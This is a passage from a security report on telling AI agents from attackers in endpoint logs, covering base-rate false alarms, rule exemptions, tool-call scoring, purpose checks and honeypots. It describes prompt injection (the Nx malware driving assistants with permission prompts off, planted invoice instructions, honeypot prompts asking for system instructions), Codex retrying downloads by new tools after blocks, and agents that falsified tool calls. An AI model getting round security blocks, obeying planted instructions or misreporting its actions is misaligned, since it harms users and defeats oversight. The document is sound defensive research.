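Some of the other examples are harder to call harmless. Claude Code closed a user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the passwords saved in Windows. Cursor tried to add a file to the folder of programs that start with the computer, and Sophos could not see what the file did. Calling this activity harmless depends partly on a judgement about who was probably at the computer.

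In the other main example, Codex was trying to install Python. At 06:47:35 it tried to download the installer from Python's official website using certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Attackers like certutil because it is already on the machine, and a rule blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later, saving to a different location. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, and three seconds after those it switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that can download files. A different rule blocked that too.

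When a log showed a block followed by a new method with the same goal, analysts used to treat the alert as urgent. Simple scripts don't adapt to a block, so somebody was probably at the keyboard and would keep trying. Sophos says this change of method separates an active adversary from a "dumb script".

A change of method after an error was never a perfect test, since a switch after three seconds could also come from a script with a prepared fallback. Harmless coding agents weaken the test much further. Quick corrections after errors were the best evidence that an agent was at work in the JADEPUFFER case, and Elastic wrote that the agent that attacked Hugging Face "optimized for whatever worked". Codex did the same with a Python installer. A change of method still suggests that something is making choices, but no longer that it is an intruder.

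The analyst has to look at the goal instead. Here the download came from python.org, which the analyst can check in seconds. Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ, quoted in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, recommends looking at what happened before and after a suspicious access. An installer followed by a Python program in the developer's project folder is less suspicious than an installer followed by reads of the password store.

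### A hundred false alarms for each attack

Even checks that take seconds add up. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, one of them on behalf of an attacker, and a detection rule catches 99% of malicious sessions and flags only 1% of harmless ones. The rule would still flag about 100 harmless sessions a day.

```
True alarms:    1 x 0.99     =   0.99 a day
False alarms:   9,999 x 0.01 =  99.99 a day

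Chance that an alarm is real:
0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) = about 1%
```

The analysts get about 100 false alarms for each true one. At ten minutes per alert, that is almost 17 hours of work a day to find one attack.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrated the problem with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber the sick. Axelsson argued that intrusion detection has the same problem, and that staff would learn to ignore all alarms if few were true.

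Changing the two rates in the invented company shows which one matters:

| Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 1 | 41% |

Flagging fewer harmless sessions changes the result much more than catching every attack, which has little effect. The rule in the last row misses three attacks in ten, but analysts would probably take its alerts seriously.

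Keeping false alarms to 1% of harmless sessions is also difficult because most rules check single commands, not whole sessions. If a session contains 200 commands and a rule wrongly flags one harmless command in 1,000, about 18% of harmless sessions produce at least one false alarm. To reach 1%, the rule can wrongly flag only one harmless command in 20,000. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but errors probably cluster, since an agent with a suspicious-looking habit repeats it.

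*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of agents doing 60 harmless tasks on Linux with 55 attacks that altered an agent's own memory, instructions or settings. Falco, which applies written rules to system activity, caught 43 of the attacks and flagged 21 of the harmless tasks. STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system, caught all 55 attacks but also flagged 58 of the harmless tasks. Two small statistical models flagged only three harmless tasks each, but they could assess only 23 of the attacks.

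At Falco's rate, the invented company would get about 3,500 false alarms a day. That figure is too pessimistic for most kinds of attack. Tampering with an agent's memory is unusually hard to recognise because agents update their own memory as part of normal work. The 60 tasks also came from only 20 scenarios.

The share of sessions that are malicious is also uncertain. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that the company's analysts had tagged as involving AI. Of these, 34 were real attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. The share of real attacks is much higher than one in a hundred, but these were cases under investigation, not raw alerts.

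Nearly all the real attacks involved fake or malicious AI products, such as a bogus Claude installer. Sophos (2026) found no confirmed case of an agent driving an attack. When a genuine coding agent's suspicious behaviour opened a case, the agent seems nearly always to have been a developer's tool. Some attacks may be missing from the count, since Sophos warns that AI assistance often leaves no trace in telemetry.

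### Exempting the agent

The quickest way to reduce false alarms is to tell the security software to ignore a known agent and everything it starts, but the software then has to recognise the agent. *FP*, a post on the forum of the security company Rapid7, describes a weak way of doing this. A rule for disguised PowerShell commands kept firing, at high priority, when Claude Code searched a computer for installed versions of Python. The customer exempted any command containing text that Claude Code puts in its temporary file names. They considered also requiring that the command come from Claude Code's own program folder, but decided that the text was enough, although any other program could include the same text.

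Recognising agents by behaviour doesn't work well either. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested two rules that look for programs that have an internet connection and run shell commands. Both flagged every "behavioural twin", a program that did the same things as an agent but connected to an ordinary web service. Their own detector, which also checked whether the service was a language model, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs, though they tested only 12 simple agents on one computer.

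Even reliably recognising a program as an agent does not show whose instructions it is following. An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, and the hijacked agent keeps its name, digital signature and user's permissions. Chen and colleagues compared 21 successful attacks on agents with 21 matching harmless runs. In all 42, the system records correctly attributed the changes to the agent, so an exemption based on that information would have covered every attack.

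The agent can also cause harm without anyone hijacking it. On 24 March 2026, according to the security company SentinelOne, Claude Code updated LiteLLM, a software library for connecting programs to language models, on a customer's Mac. The new version contained a password stealer and had been published by attackers a few hours earlier. Claude Code was running with its permission prompts turned off, so nobody reviewed the update. SentinelOne's software stopped the hidden code as it began to run, "regardless of what initiated the install". The company is praising its own product, but any security software that ignored whatever Claude Code started would have let the code run.

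### Tuning by parent process

A narrower approach changes particular rules for particular programs. Operating systems record which program started which, and security software can follow this chain, called process lineage, back to the agent. The Hacker News (2026) suggests adjusting execution rules according to the agent's process and its descendants, the folder it works in, or the reputation of the site it downloads from. Rules on stolen credentials would still apply to every program. Codex could then fetch its installer from python.org, but the browser skill would still set off an alert.

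Here is how three policies would treat six invented events, most of them modelled on the cases above:

| Event | Ignore agents completely | Turn off execution rules for agents | No exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches for Python | no alert | no alert | false alarm |
| Agent downloads an installer with certutil | no alert | no alert | false alarm |
| Browser skill decrypts stored data | no alert | false alarm | false alarm |
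| Agent installs a package that runs hidden code | **missed** | **missed at first** | caught |
| Hijacked agent reads saved passwords | **missed** | caught | caught |
| Intruder without an agent reads saved passwords | caught | caught | caught |

The middle policy does well but is weak in the fourth row. The detection that stopped the LiteLLM code was based on how the code ran, so turning off execution rules under an agent would have removed it. A credential rule might still have caught the stealer, but only later, when it tried to access the passwords. Limiting the exception to downloads from known sites would not have helped either, because the malicious version came from the official package registry.

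A program's link to the agent that started it is also easy to lose. In the GStack example, PowerShell decrypted the browser data several steps below Claude Code, so a rule that checks only the immediate parent would not connect the two. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* matches the names of AI programs, so it would probably miss a helper program like this one. In a July 2026 case that Elastic describes, a tunnelling program first appeared under a command shell and later under the Mac's system launcher. A program started by the operating system is not the agent's descendant, so neither an exception for descendants nor a rule that watches them applies.

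Elastic (2026) also uses lineage in the opposite way, with a rule that raises other alerts from its endpoint software to critical if a coding agent is among the program's ancestors, because the agent may be a victim of prompt injection or a malicious add-on. On computers like those in Sophos' study, such a rule could put a lot of harmless activity at the top of the queue. It makes more sense for a company where agents rarely set off alerts.

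### Rules on outcomes

The alternative is to keep rules that detect harmful outcomes, such as reading saved passwords or setting a program to run again after a restart, and apply them to people and agents. These rules catch both human intruders and hijacked agents. Sophos and The Hacker News both favour this approach for credential access, and it seems the safest default on the evidence so far.

Harmless agents set off these rules repeatedly. If the browser skill sets off a credential rule every morning, analysts will learn to close that alert, and developers will ask for the rule to be removed. If the rule also blocks the activity, it breaks a feature that somebody wanted.

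Outcomes are also hard to distinguish from ordinary work. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes trying to write rules for a worm that spread through JavaScript packages and tampered with developers' AI assistants. Of the 14 behaviours the company investigated, nine gave a usable signal, and only two were precise enough to show customers as alerts. The rest looked like developers' normal tools. The rules that worked combined lineage with a narrow target, such as one kind of program touching a file it rarely has reason to touch. CrowdStrike kept the less precise rules as silent alerts, which its engineers can combine with other evidence. It thinks AI tools need their own baselines.

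An outcome rule can leave the analyst unsure whether the activity was harmless. In the Mac case, Claude Code's child processes had sent a password to a temporary web address, made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet, and set the connection to restart automatically. Elastic could not tell whether a developer was checking a private dashboard from elsewhere or something worse was happening. It advises analysts to record both explanations and never to close such alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor started the programs.

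Claude Code could run with fewer permission prompts in that case, as in the LiteLLM case and one of Sophos' credential examples. Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* alerts when somebody starts an agent that way, and The Hacker News recommends that administrators disable the mode. Disabling it gives a person the chance to refuse a risky action, although people who approve hundreds of prompts a day may not read them.

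Sometimes a harmless agent and an intruder are active on the same computer. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a Linux user who asked Codex to deal with loud fans in March 2026. The cause was a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Codex limited the miner's processor use, which quietened the fans but left the miner running. When the user installed Huntress' security software the next day, commands from both Codex and the intruders appeared among the alerts. Analysts had to sort them one by one, and attributing them all to Codex would have left the miner in place.

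## Agents with valid credentials: constant authentication and tool calls that do not fit the declared purpose

Harmless coding agents can trigger detection rules, but an agent can also do something its owner never wanted without triggering any, because it uses an account and permissions that the company gave it. An attacker may have hijacked it through prompt injection, or it may have strayed from its task on its own. Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a post for the SIEM vendor Splunk, points out that identity shows who acted and authorisation shows whether they had permission, but neither shows whether anyone expected the action.

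Defenders look for unexpected actions by checking when an account logs in, in what order an agent calls its tools, and how well each call fits the agent's task.

### The Nx compromise

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. They had stolen the project's publishing token through a flaw in its automated workflows, according to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the project. Installing one of these versions ran a script that collected access tokens and other secrets. The script then looked for the command-line AI assistants Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission prompts turned off and told it to list files that might be valuable. Finally, it used the victim's GitHub login to upload the results to a new public repository.

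Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were available for four hours, but Kurmi (2025) says just over five hours in *s1ngularity*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity.

The attackers needed no new credentials on the victims' machines. The assistants were already installed and ran with the developers' permissions, and GitHub accepted the uploads because the tokens were genuine. McCarty, quoted in Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, called this an evolution of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted software already on the machine.

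The assistants were not very effective at stealing data. The cloud security company Wiz studied leaked data from more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,700 affected users, and its *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half of the victims had at least one of the assistants. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Wiz links some refusals to instructions that mentioned penetration testing. Almost a quarter of the Gemini sessions failed because its default settings confined it to its working folder. The AI search led to stolen data in less than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. More than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in all, most of them taken by ordinary code in the same malware.

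The Nx team recognised the packages as fake because they lacked a provenance signature, which links a package to the system that built it. Most victims did not notice the attack, and the uploads often went to developers' personal GitHub accounts, which do not appear in their employers' logs. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they had not heard of it before.

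The developers' computers would have held better evidence, because package installers do not normally start an AI assistant with its permission prompts turned off. Elastic's existing rule for that launch mode could have matched, although developers also start assistants that way.

Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories. The attackers used such tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. To detect this stage, Wiz recommends searching GitHub's audit logs for a single user who copies many repositories in a short time. This check works even when the token is valid because it depends on what the account did.

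### Logins around the clock

People sleep, eat and take weekends off, so their accounts have long periods without logins. Software need not have any. A simple measure of this is the longest gap between logins in a week:

```
Period:     the past 7 days
Method:     list the account's logins in order, adding the
            start and end of the period to the list;
            find the longest gap between neighbouring entries
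Condition:  the account belongs to a person, and
            its longest gap is under 4 hours
Action:     raise an alert
```

The list has to include the start and end of the period. Otherwise, an account with only two logins, five minutes apart, would have a longest gap of five minutes and look extremely busy.

Two invented accounts illustrate the rule. An accountant logs in several times each weekday, first at 08:50 and last at 17:20. A backup program logs in every hour through its own service account. In the second week, someone runs an agent on the accountant's account, and it logs in every 40 minutes, day and night.

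| Account | Longest gap, Monday to Sunday, week 1 | Longest gap, week 2 | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 54 hours 40 minutes (from 17:20 on Friday) | 40 minutes | In week 2 |
| Backup program | 1 hour | 1 hour | Never, because it is not a person's account |

Hardly anybody goes a week without a four-hour break, so the alert on the accountant's account is strong evidence that software is using it. The same pattern is normal on the backup account, which a program uses, so a rule that ignored the difference would fire there every week.

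The rule is slow, however. If the agent starts at 09:00 on a Monday and the SIEM runs the rule continuously, the accountant's weekend gap, which ended at 08:50 that morning, stays in the seven-day period until the following Monday. The alert comes shortly after 04:50 on that second Monday. Shortening the period to 24 hours would bring the alert forward to Tuesday morning, but the rule would also fire on an administrator who works through the night to repair a server.

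Many attacks end long before a rule for round-the-clock activity could detect them. The Nx script ran once, when the developer installed the package, and the first marimo intrusion took 69 minutes. Such a rule would help mainly against an agent that keeps access to an account for days.

The alert also shows only that software is using the account, not whose software it is. An email program that renews its session every half hour would look the same, as would an assistant working overnight at an employee's request. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, 78% counted AI agents and machine identities as insider risks. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) explains that such an agent acts on a person's behalf with that person's permissions.

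Defenders can't rely on time of day to spot misuse of an account made for software. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, written by an executive at Exabeam, notes that activity at three in the morning is not inherently suspicious for an agent but might be for an employee. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detection system that makes this distinction, with baselines for 16 kinds of behaviour. These include the hours people work and the devices and datasets they use, as well as the outside addresses that software jobs contact and the programs they run.

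### Scoring the order of tool calls

A baseline for an agent can also cover the order in which it performs tasks. For example, a hypothetical agent that handles a company's invoices usually reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and drafts a payment. It is also connected to the personnel database but has never used it.

The defender counts how often each call has followed another in past runs and turns the counts into probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which uses such counts to estimate how reliably agents finish their work, adds one to every count:

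```
probability that B follows A =
    (times B followed A + 1)
    / (times anything followed A + number of possible next steps)
```

Without the added one, a step that has never occurred would have a probability of zero. The score uses the logarithm of the probability, which is infinite at zero, so every new combination of tools would get the worst possible score, no matter how short the records were.

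The invoice agent has eight tools, and a run can also end in success or failure, which makes ten possible next steps. Suppose the records contain 990 next steps after each tool:

| Step | Times seen | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice, then look up supplier | 899 of 990 | 900/1,000 = 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Look up supplier, then draft payment | 799 of 990 | 800/1,000 = 0.8 | 0.22 |
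| Draft payment, then open personnel database | 0 of 990 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 6.91 |

The negative logarithm is close to zero for an expected step and large for a rare one. The score for a run is the average:

```
First two steps:   (0.11 + 0.22) / 2        = 0.16
All three steps:   (0.11 + 0.22 + 6.91) / 3 = 2.4
```

With an alert threshold of 1, opening the personnel database raises an alert, although the agent had permission to open it.

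Over a long run, the average can hide one odd call by a hijacked agent, even if the agent isn't trying to hide it. If the agent had first made 100 ordinary calls with an average score of 0.16, the same step would raise the average only to 0.23. Scoring only the last few calls, or the single rarest one, avoids this but gives more weight to every harmless but unusual call.

The threshold also has to suit the agent. *Taxi* (2026) studied agents that examined code for vulnerabilities, and sorted their actions into 29 behaviours. Knowing an agent's current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits. On the scale used above, 3.3 bits is an average score of about 2.3, so these agents scored nearly as high in ordinary work as the invoice agent did after opening the personnel database. An agent that chooses its own steps is harder to monitor this way than one that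 repeats a routine.

The same work suggests that pairs of calls are enough, at least for those agents, because knowing the step before the current one reduced the uncertainty by at most another 0.02 bits. Longer sequences also need far more data. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into only four types, estimates that reliable statistics need about 300 recorded runs for pairs, 1,500 for triples and 5,000 for sequences of four. In the same project, the first 92 runs were too few to show that longer runs succeeded more often. When 347 runs showed this, the project dropped a rule that seems to have been meant to cut off long runs.

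Harmless work does not always follow one order. A clinic's agent, for example, might look up the orthopaedic department before or after the psychiatric one. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that allows for this by learning which tools can be called in any order and which must come earlier. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each short group of calls makes sense. A new run can fail because its order is wrong or because its content does not fit, as when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department.

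The detector was tested on an agent that directs patients to clinics and another that submits purchasing requests, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs recorded for each. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it caught 97% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The published precision and accuracy fit a test with 300 harmless runs per agent. If that was the test, the detector also flagged about 8% of the harmless clinic runs and about 6% of the harmless purchasing runs.

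Those results depend heavily on the language model. By the same calculation, the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 1% to 36% across five models and two agents. A company that replaced the model in such a detector would have to measure the false positive rate again.

Liu and colleagues also tested the detector at a technology company whose staff attacked a production agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It caught 132 of 140 attacks by checking the order of the agent's steps. In one attack, a planted file made the agent write its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe, and the order of these otherwise ordinary steps was the only sign of the attack.

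### The usual tools on the wrong target

Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the agent pay the attacker's bank account instead of the supplier's. The agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and drafts a payment, as it does every day. The sequence score is 0.16. A score built only from tool names cannot distinguish this run from a legitimate one, because the account number is in the arguments, the details the agent passes to a tool.

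*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much the text of tool calls helps a detector find attacks. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 harmless agent sessions and 3,797 in which someone had altered the tools' inputs, outputs or both. One detector used the name of each tool, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments. It scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Another detector, which used the text of the arguments and responses converted into numbers that represent its meaning, scored 0.92. Simpler statistical models that also used the text reached 0.975, and one of them caught 93% of the attacks while flagging 7% of the harmless sessions.

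The detector without the text first scored much higher, at 0.90, when the same tasks appeared in both its training and test data, because it had learned which tools went with which tasks. A vendor's demonstration on familiar tasks could mislead a buyer in the same way.

Even with the text, the invoice fraud would be difficult to catch. Zavrak's neural network found 21 of the 57 attacks (37%) that changed only the arguments, because one different account number or file path barely changes the meaning of a request. It found 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and responses. Results were also worse on ATBench, a more varied collection of short sessions, where the statistical model that had done so well caught 64% of attacks and flagged 27% of harmless sessions. RAS-Eval may overstate the detectors' accuracy, since all its attacks involve a single language model, whose writing style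 the detectors could have learned.

Brief diversions are also hard to detect. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 artificial agent runs and labelled each step as harmless, the arrival of a planted instruction, work for the attacker, or the refusal of an instruction. A simple detector based on surface features caught 88% of the runs in which the agent served the attacker until the end, but only 8% of those in which it did one or two things for the attacker and then returned to its task. Overall, it found 55% of attacks and flagged about one in ten harmless runs. The detector was meant as a baseline, and all the runs came from one model, but a single changed payment in a day of legitimate ones is the same kind of brief diversion.

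### Comparing each action with the task

A purpose check compares an agent's tool calls with its task rather than its history. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes one such check in detail. Shavit works at Silverfort, which sells identity security products.

A language model uses the user's request and the list of available tools to write a plan. The plan lists the tools the task needs, any arguments the request already fixes, and any order the steps must follow. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the plan. Instructions planted in an email or web page cannot change the plan, because the model writes it before the agent reads anything from outside.

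In one test, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups. An attacker has planted an instruction in the event's description to send them an email, and the agent tries to follow it. The check blocks the call because sending email is not in the plan.

Shavit tested the check on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for studying prompt injection. Without the check, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded. With the full check, only 3.3% would have succeeded, but it also flagged 40% of the harmless tasks. A plan that only listed permitted tools let 10.2% of the attacks through and flagged 16% of the harmless tasks.

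Most of the false positives came from strict rules on order and from harmless lookups missing from the plan. Shavit therefore dropped the rules on order and let the agent read the user's own data freely, but still checked anything that wrote data or sent it elsewhere. This version blocked 9% of the harmless tasks and flagged about another 17% for review, and 4.3% of the attacks would have succeeded.

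These are estimates from replayed logs of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. A newer model, GPT-5.2, did not follow the planted instructions in any of 20 trial runs, so the check had nothing to stop. AgentDojo's own defence, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, cut the attack success rate to 6.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed. It is unclear whether the more elaborate check is worth the extra false alarms.

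Shavit also compared the purpose check with behavioural baselines, using artificial sessions for 12 invented users. The next table shows the share of malicious calls each method caught with its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls. Random guessing would catch 5% of the malicious calls.

| Method | Agent hijacked during a task | Another person takes over the session | User's behaviour changes gradually |
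|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the task | 76% | 5% | 5% |
| Baseline from the user's earlier sessions | 7% | 24% | 13% |
| Baseline from the current session | 11% | 12% | 15% |

The purpose check is much better at catching a hijacked agent but useless when the attacker gives the agent its task. An attacker who takes over an employee's session and asks for the staff records has set a new task, and opening the personnel database fits it. The baselines can flag requests unlike the employee's usual ones, but they missed at least three-quarters of such calls. At a 5% false-positive rate, a harmless session of average length, about 51 calls, would also produce two or three false flags.

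The Nx malware was in the same position as that intruder, because it started a fresh session and wrote the instructions itself. It instructed the assistant to search for valuable files, so a check of the assistant's actions against its task would have found nothing wrong.

A check against a standing role might have done better. If the assistant's registered purpose is to edit one project, a search through the whole home folder does not fit that purpose, whoever asked for it. Gemini's restriction to its working folder had roughly this effect and stopped almost a quarter of the attempts. Shavit suggests that a plan tied to a user's standing role might also detect a takeover, but did not test this idea.

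An agent's declared role has to be narrow to be useful for detection. OpenAI's test agents were meant to hack, so staff had an innocent explanation for the port sweep.

The invented invoice agent shows how the methods differ:

| What happens | Score on the order of calls | Check against the task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice sends the agent to the personnel database | alert | alert |
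| Hidden text changes the bank account on a payment | **missed** | **missed**, unless the task or a trusted record fixes the account |
| A manager asks the agent to check an expense claim against a staff record | false alarm | no alert |
| A thief using the manager's login asks for all staff records | alert | **missed** |

Even the purpose check has trouble with the bank account, because a request such as "pay this month's invoices" contains no account numbers. In Shavit's plans, 61% of the steps left the arguments unrestricted. The company could compare the account with its own supplier records, provided the agent cannot edit them.

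### What the log has to record

Scoring the order of calls needs fairly little information. Liu and colleagues used only what a gateway between the agent and its tools can record: the inputs, the outputs and their order. A purpose check also needs the assignment and the person who gave it. This is an invented record:

```
Time:          10:41:07
Agent:         invoice-agent
Acting for:    h.patel
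Task:          pay invoice 4471 from Northgate Supplies
Tool:          draft payment
Arguments:     invoice 4471; 2,310.00; account ending 0932
```

The task lets an analyst check whether invoice 4471 came from Northgate, whether the amount is right and whether account 0932 belongs to the supplier. Without it, the analyst can see only that the agent drafted a payment, which it does all day. The "Acting for" line identifies someone the analyst can ask, and it lets a baseline compare the request with that person's usual requests.

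Many systems record only part of this. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, one software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case, the security team may have the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if another program created the agent for a single job.

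Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, adds fields for the record's source and the version of the policy that applied at the time. The source matters because an agent's own report is weaker evidence than a record from the gateway or from the system that received the request. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified their tool calls. The version matters because a company that restricts an agent's role on Tuesday should not treat actions it allowed on Monday as violations.

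Brömme also distinguishes an event that did not happen from one that was not recorded. Suppose every payment over 2,000 needs a manager's approval, and the log contains the payment but no approval. If the approval system was working and sending its records, the missing approval is a reason to investigate. If its logging was down for that hour, the correct finding is "unknown". The paper is conceptual and contains no detection results, but the distinction would spare analysts some false accusations. Even a confirmed deviation does not prove an attack, since the agent may have made a mistake.

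Recording tasks and arguments means the log contains customers' names, bank details and whatever employees type into their requests. In Trellix's survey, privacy, legal and compliance limits were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents, at 46%. An organisation that cannot store this text has only tool names and metadata, and with those Zavrak's detector did only slightly better than guessing.

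### Vendors' claims and the Abnormal AI survey

Security companies sell much of this as agent behaviour analytics, which keeps baselines for agents like those they already keep for people. Their arguments are often sensible. Sharad warns that judging agents by human standards risks many false positives, while treating them as ordinary automation risks missing real anomalies. But the evidence they offer is a training session in which Splunk's product catches a simulated attack. This shows that the product can work, but without a detection or false-positive rate.

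WWT, a technology reseller, goes further and claims that no detection rule would fire on an agent that reads a document, queries the customer and personnel databases, opens a support ticket and sets up a cloud server within four minutes, all with permission. That depends on the agent's history. If it had never used the personnel database, a baseline rule for first-time access could fire, like the one for stored secrets that suited the marimo case. WWT's claim holds if the agent has taken every step before and only the combination is new, which is the kind of activity sequence scoring is designed to detect.

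Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. The assessment found that 83% of the defences claimed for these agents lacked independent verification. It also found that 38% of the agents could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to raise an alarm, so for those agents even accurate detection would help only with the clean-up.

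In November 2026 Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 46% considered themselves not at all effective at establishing what is normal for their agents, while about two in five rated themselves very or extremely effective, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*.

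About 76% of respondents said their organisations kept baselines for people's logins, but only about half did so for AI agents, and a similar share for service accounts. Yet 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. These answers are hard to reconcile unless respondents were thinking of predictable software such as backup programs. All the answers are self-assessments, and nobody tested whether the teams that rated themselves highly could detect a hijacked agent.

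When asked where they would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, 43% of respondents chose AI agents. The next most common answer was API integrations, at 14%. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies would first have to find out which agents they have and who is responsible for each, because the agents were in use before controls were in place.

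## Honeypot experiments that tell agents from people and scripts

Most of the methods described so far require defenders to know what an account or an agent normally does. Honeypots remove that requirement. A honeypot is a decoy computer that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so defenders can treat every visitor as a suspect. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, that this spares analysts from searching for attacks among large numbers of harmless logs. Since 2024 researchers have also used honeypots to find out whether a visitor is a person, a script or an AI agent.

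### A server with a message for language models

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, describe a decoy server. They modified Cowrie, a free program that imitates an SSH server (SSH is the standard way of typing commands on a remote machine). They ran it at 10 internet addresses in several countries, gave it some names that sounded like government defence sites, and got it listed in the search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

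The server's greeting, some command outputs and some files contained a message written for a language model. One version asked the model to run a meaningless command before continuing with its task. An ordinary script cannot understand such a request. If a visitor complied, the server asked it to reveal its original instructions.

A person could read the message and play along, so Reworr and Volkov added a speed test. Agents that they had built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read the message and type a reply. Speed alone doesn't identify an agent, because most of the bots that attacked the honeypot were just as fast. An agent has to pass both tests:

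| Visitor | Acts on the planted message | Answers within about 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Sometimes | No |
| Agent | Often | Usually, in the 2024 tests |

In about three months, up to January 2025, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents. Reworr and Volkov describe only two of the eight. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, right at the limit, and did what the message asked, but it never revealed its instructions. That is only a weak reason to doubt that it was an agent, since their own test agents were also less likely to reveal their instructions than to follow other planted requests. The other often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person who happened to comply. It is hard to know how many of the remaining six resembled the slow one.

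The count could also be too low, because an agent that noticed the message and ignored it would have looked like an ordinary bot.

### Fourteen suspects in 16 million interactions

The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. Fourteen visits had passed the planted-message test, and three of those had also passed the speed test.

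The 14 visits probably came from fewer than 14 attackers. Ten came from three addresses, two of them nearly consecutive, and none of these ten visits passed the speed test. A visitor who returns several times and answers slowly could easily be a person. The three visits that passed both tests came from addresses in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore, each of which appeared once.

Between January and December 2025 the honeypot recorded another 8.5 million or so interactions but only six more suspected agents, so agents were not becoming more common among its visitors. The project's earlier write-up, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, concluded that AI hacking agents were "real but rare".

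That conclusion covers only attackers who would try a random SSH server. Such servers mostly attract programs that scan huge numbers of internet addresses, and an agent sent after a particular company has no reason to visit them. GTG-1002 was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations in the same year. In 2026 the agents in the second marimo intrusion and the JADEPUFFER case both seem to have responded to text Sysdig had planted. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, note that criminals and spies were using ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, within weeks of its release in July. "Rare" is therefore probably out of date, although the honeypot cannot show how common agent attacks have become.

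Planted messages are also becoming less reliable. Developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, according to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which uses decoys to tell one model from another. In Shavit's trial, GPT-5.2 ignored such instructions in all 20 runs. A visitor that ignores the message might therefore be a script or a well-trained agent. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* offers 15 techniques for exposing or obstructing agents. Most of the techniques need no planted instructions, and some use fake credentials designed to attract language models.

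A visitor that responds may still be a web crawler and not an agent. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) tried to tell the two apart in April by hiding text in a researcher's web pages that asked agents to visit an address and add their own name to the request. Only requests that included a name counted as full confirmation, because a crawler could follow the address but would probably not fill in the name.

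### The pauses between commands

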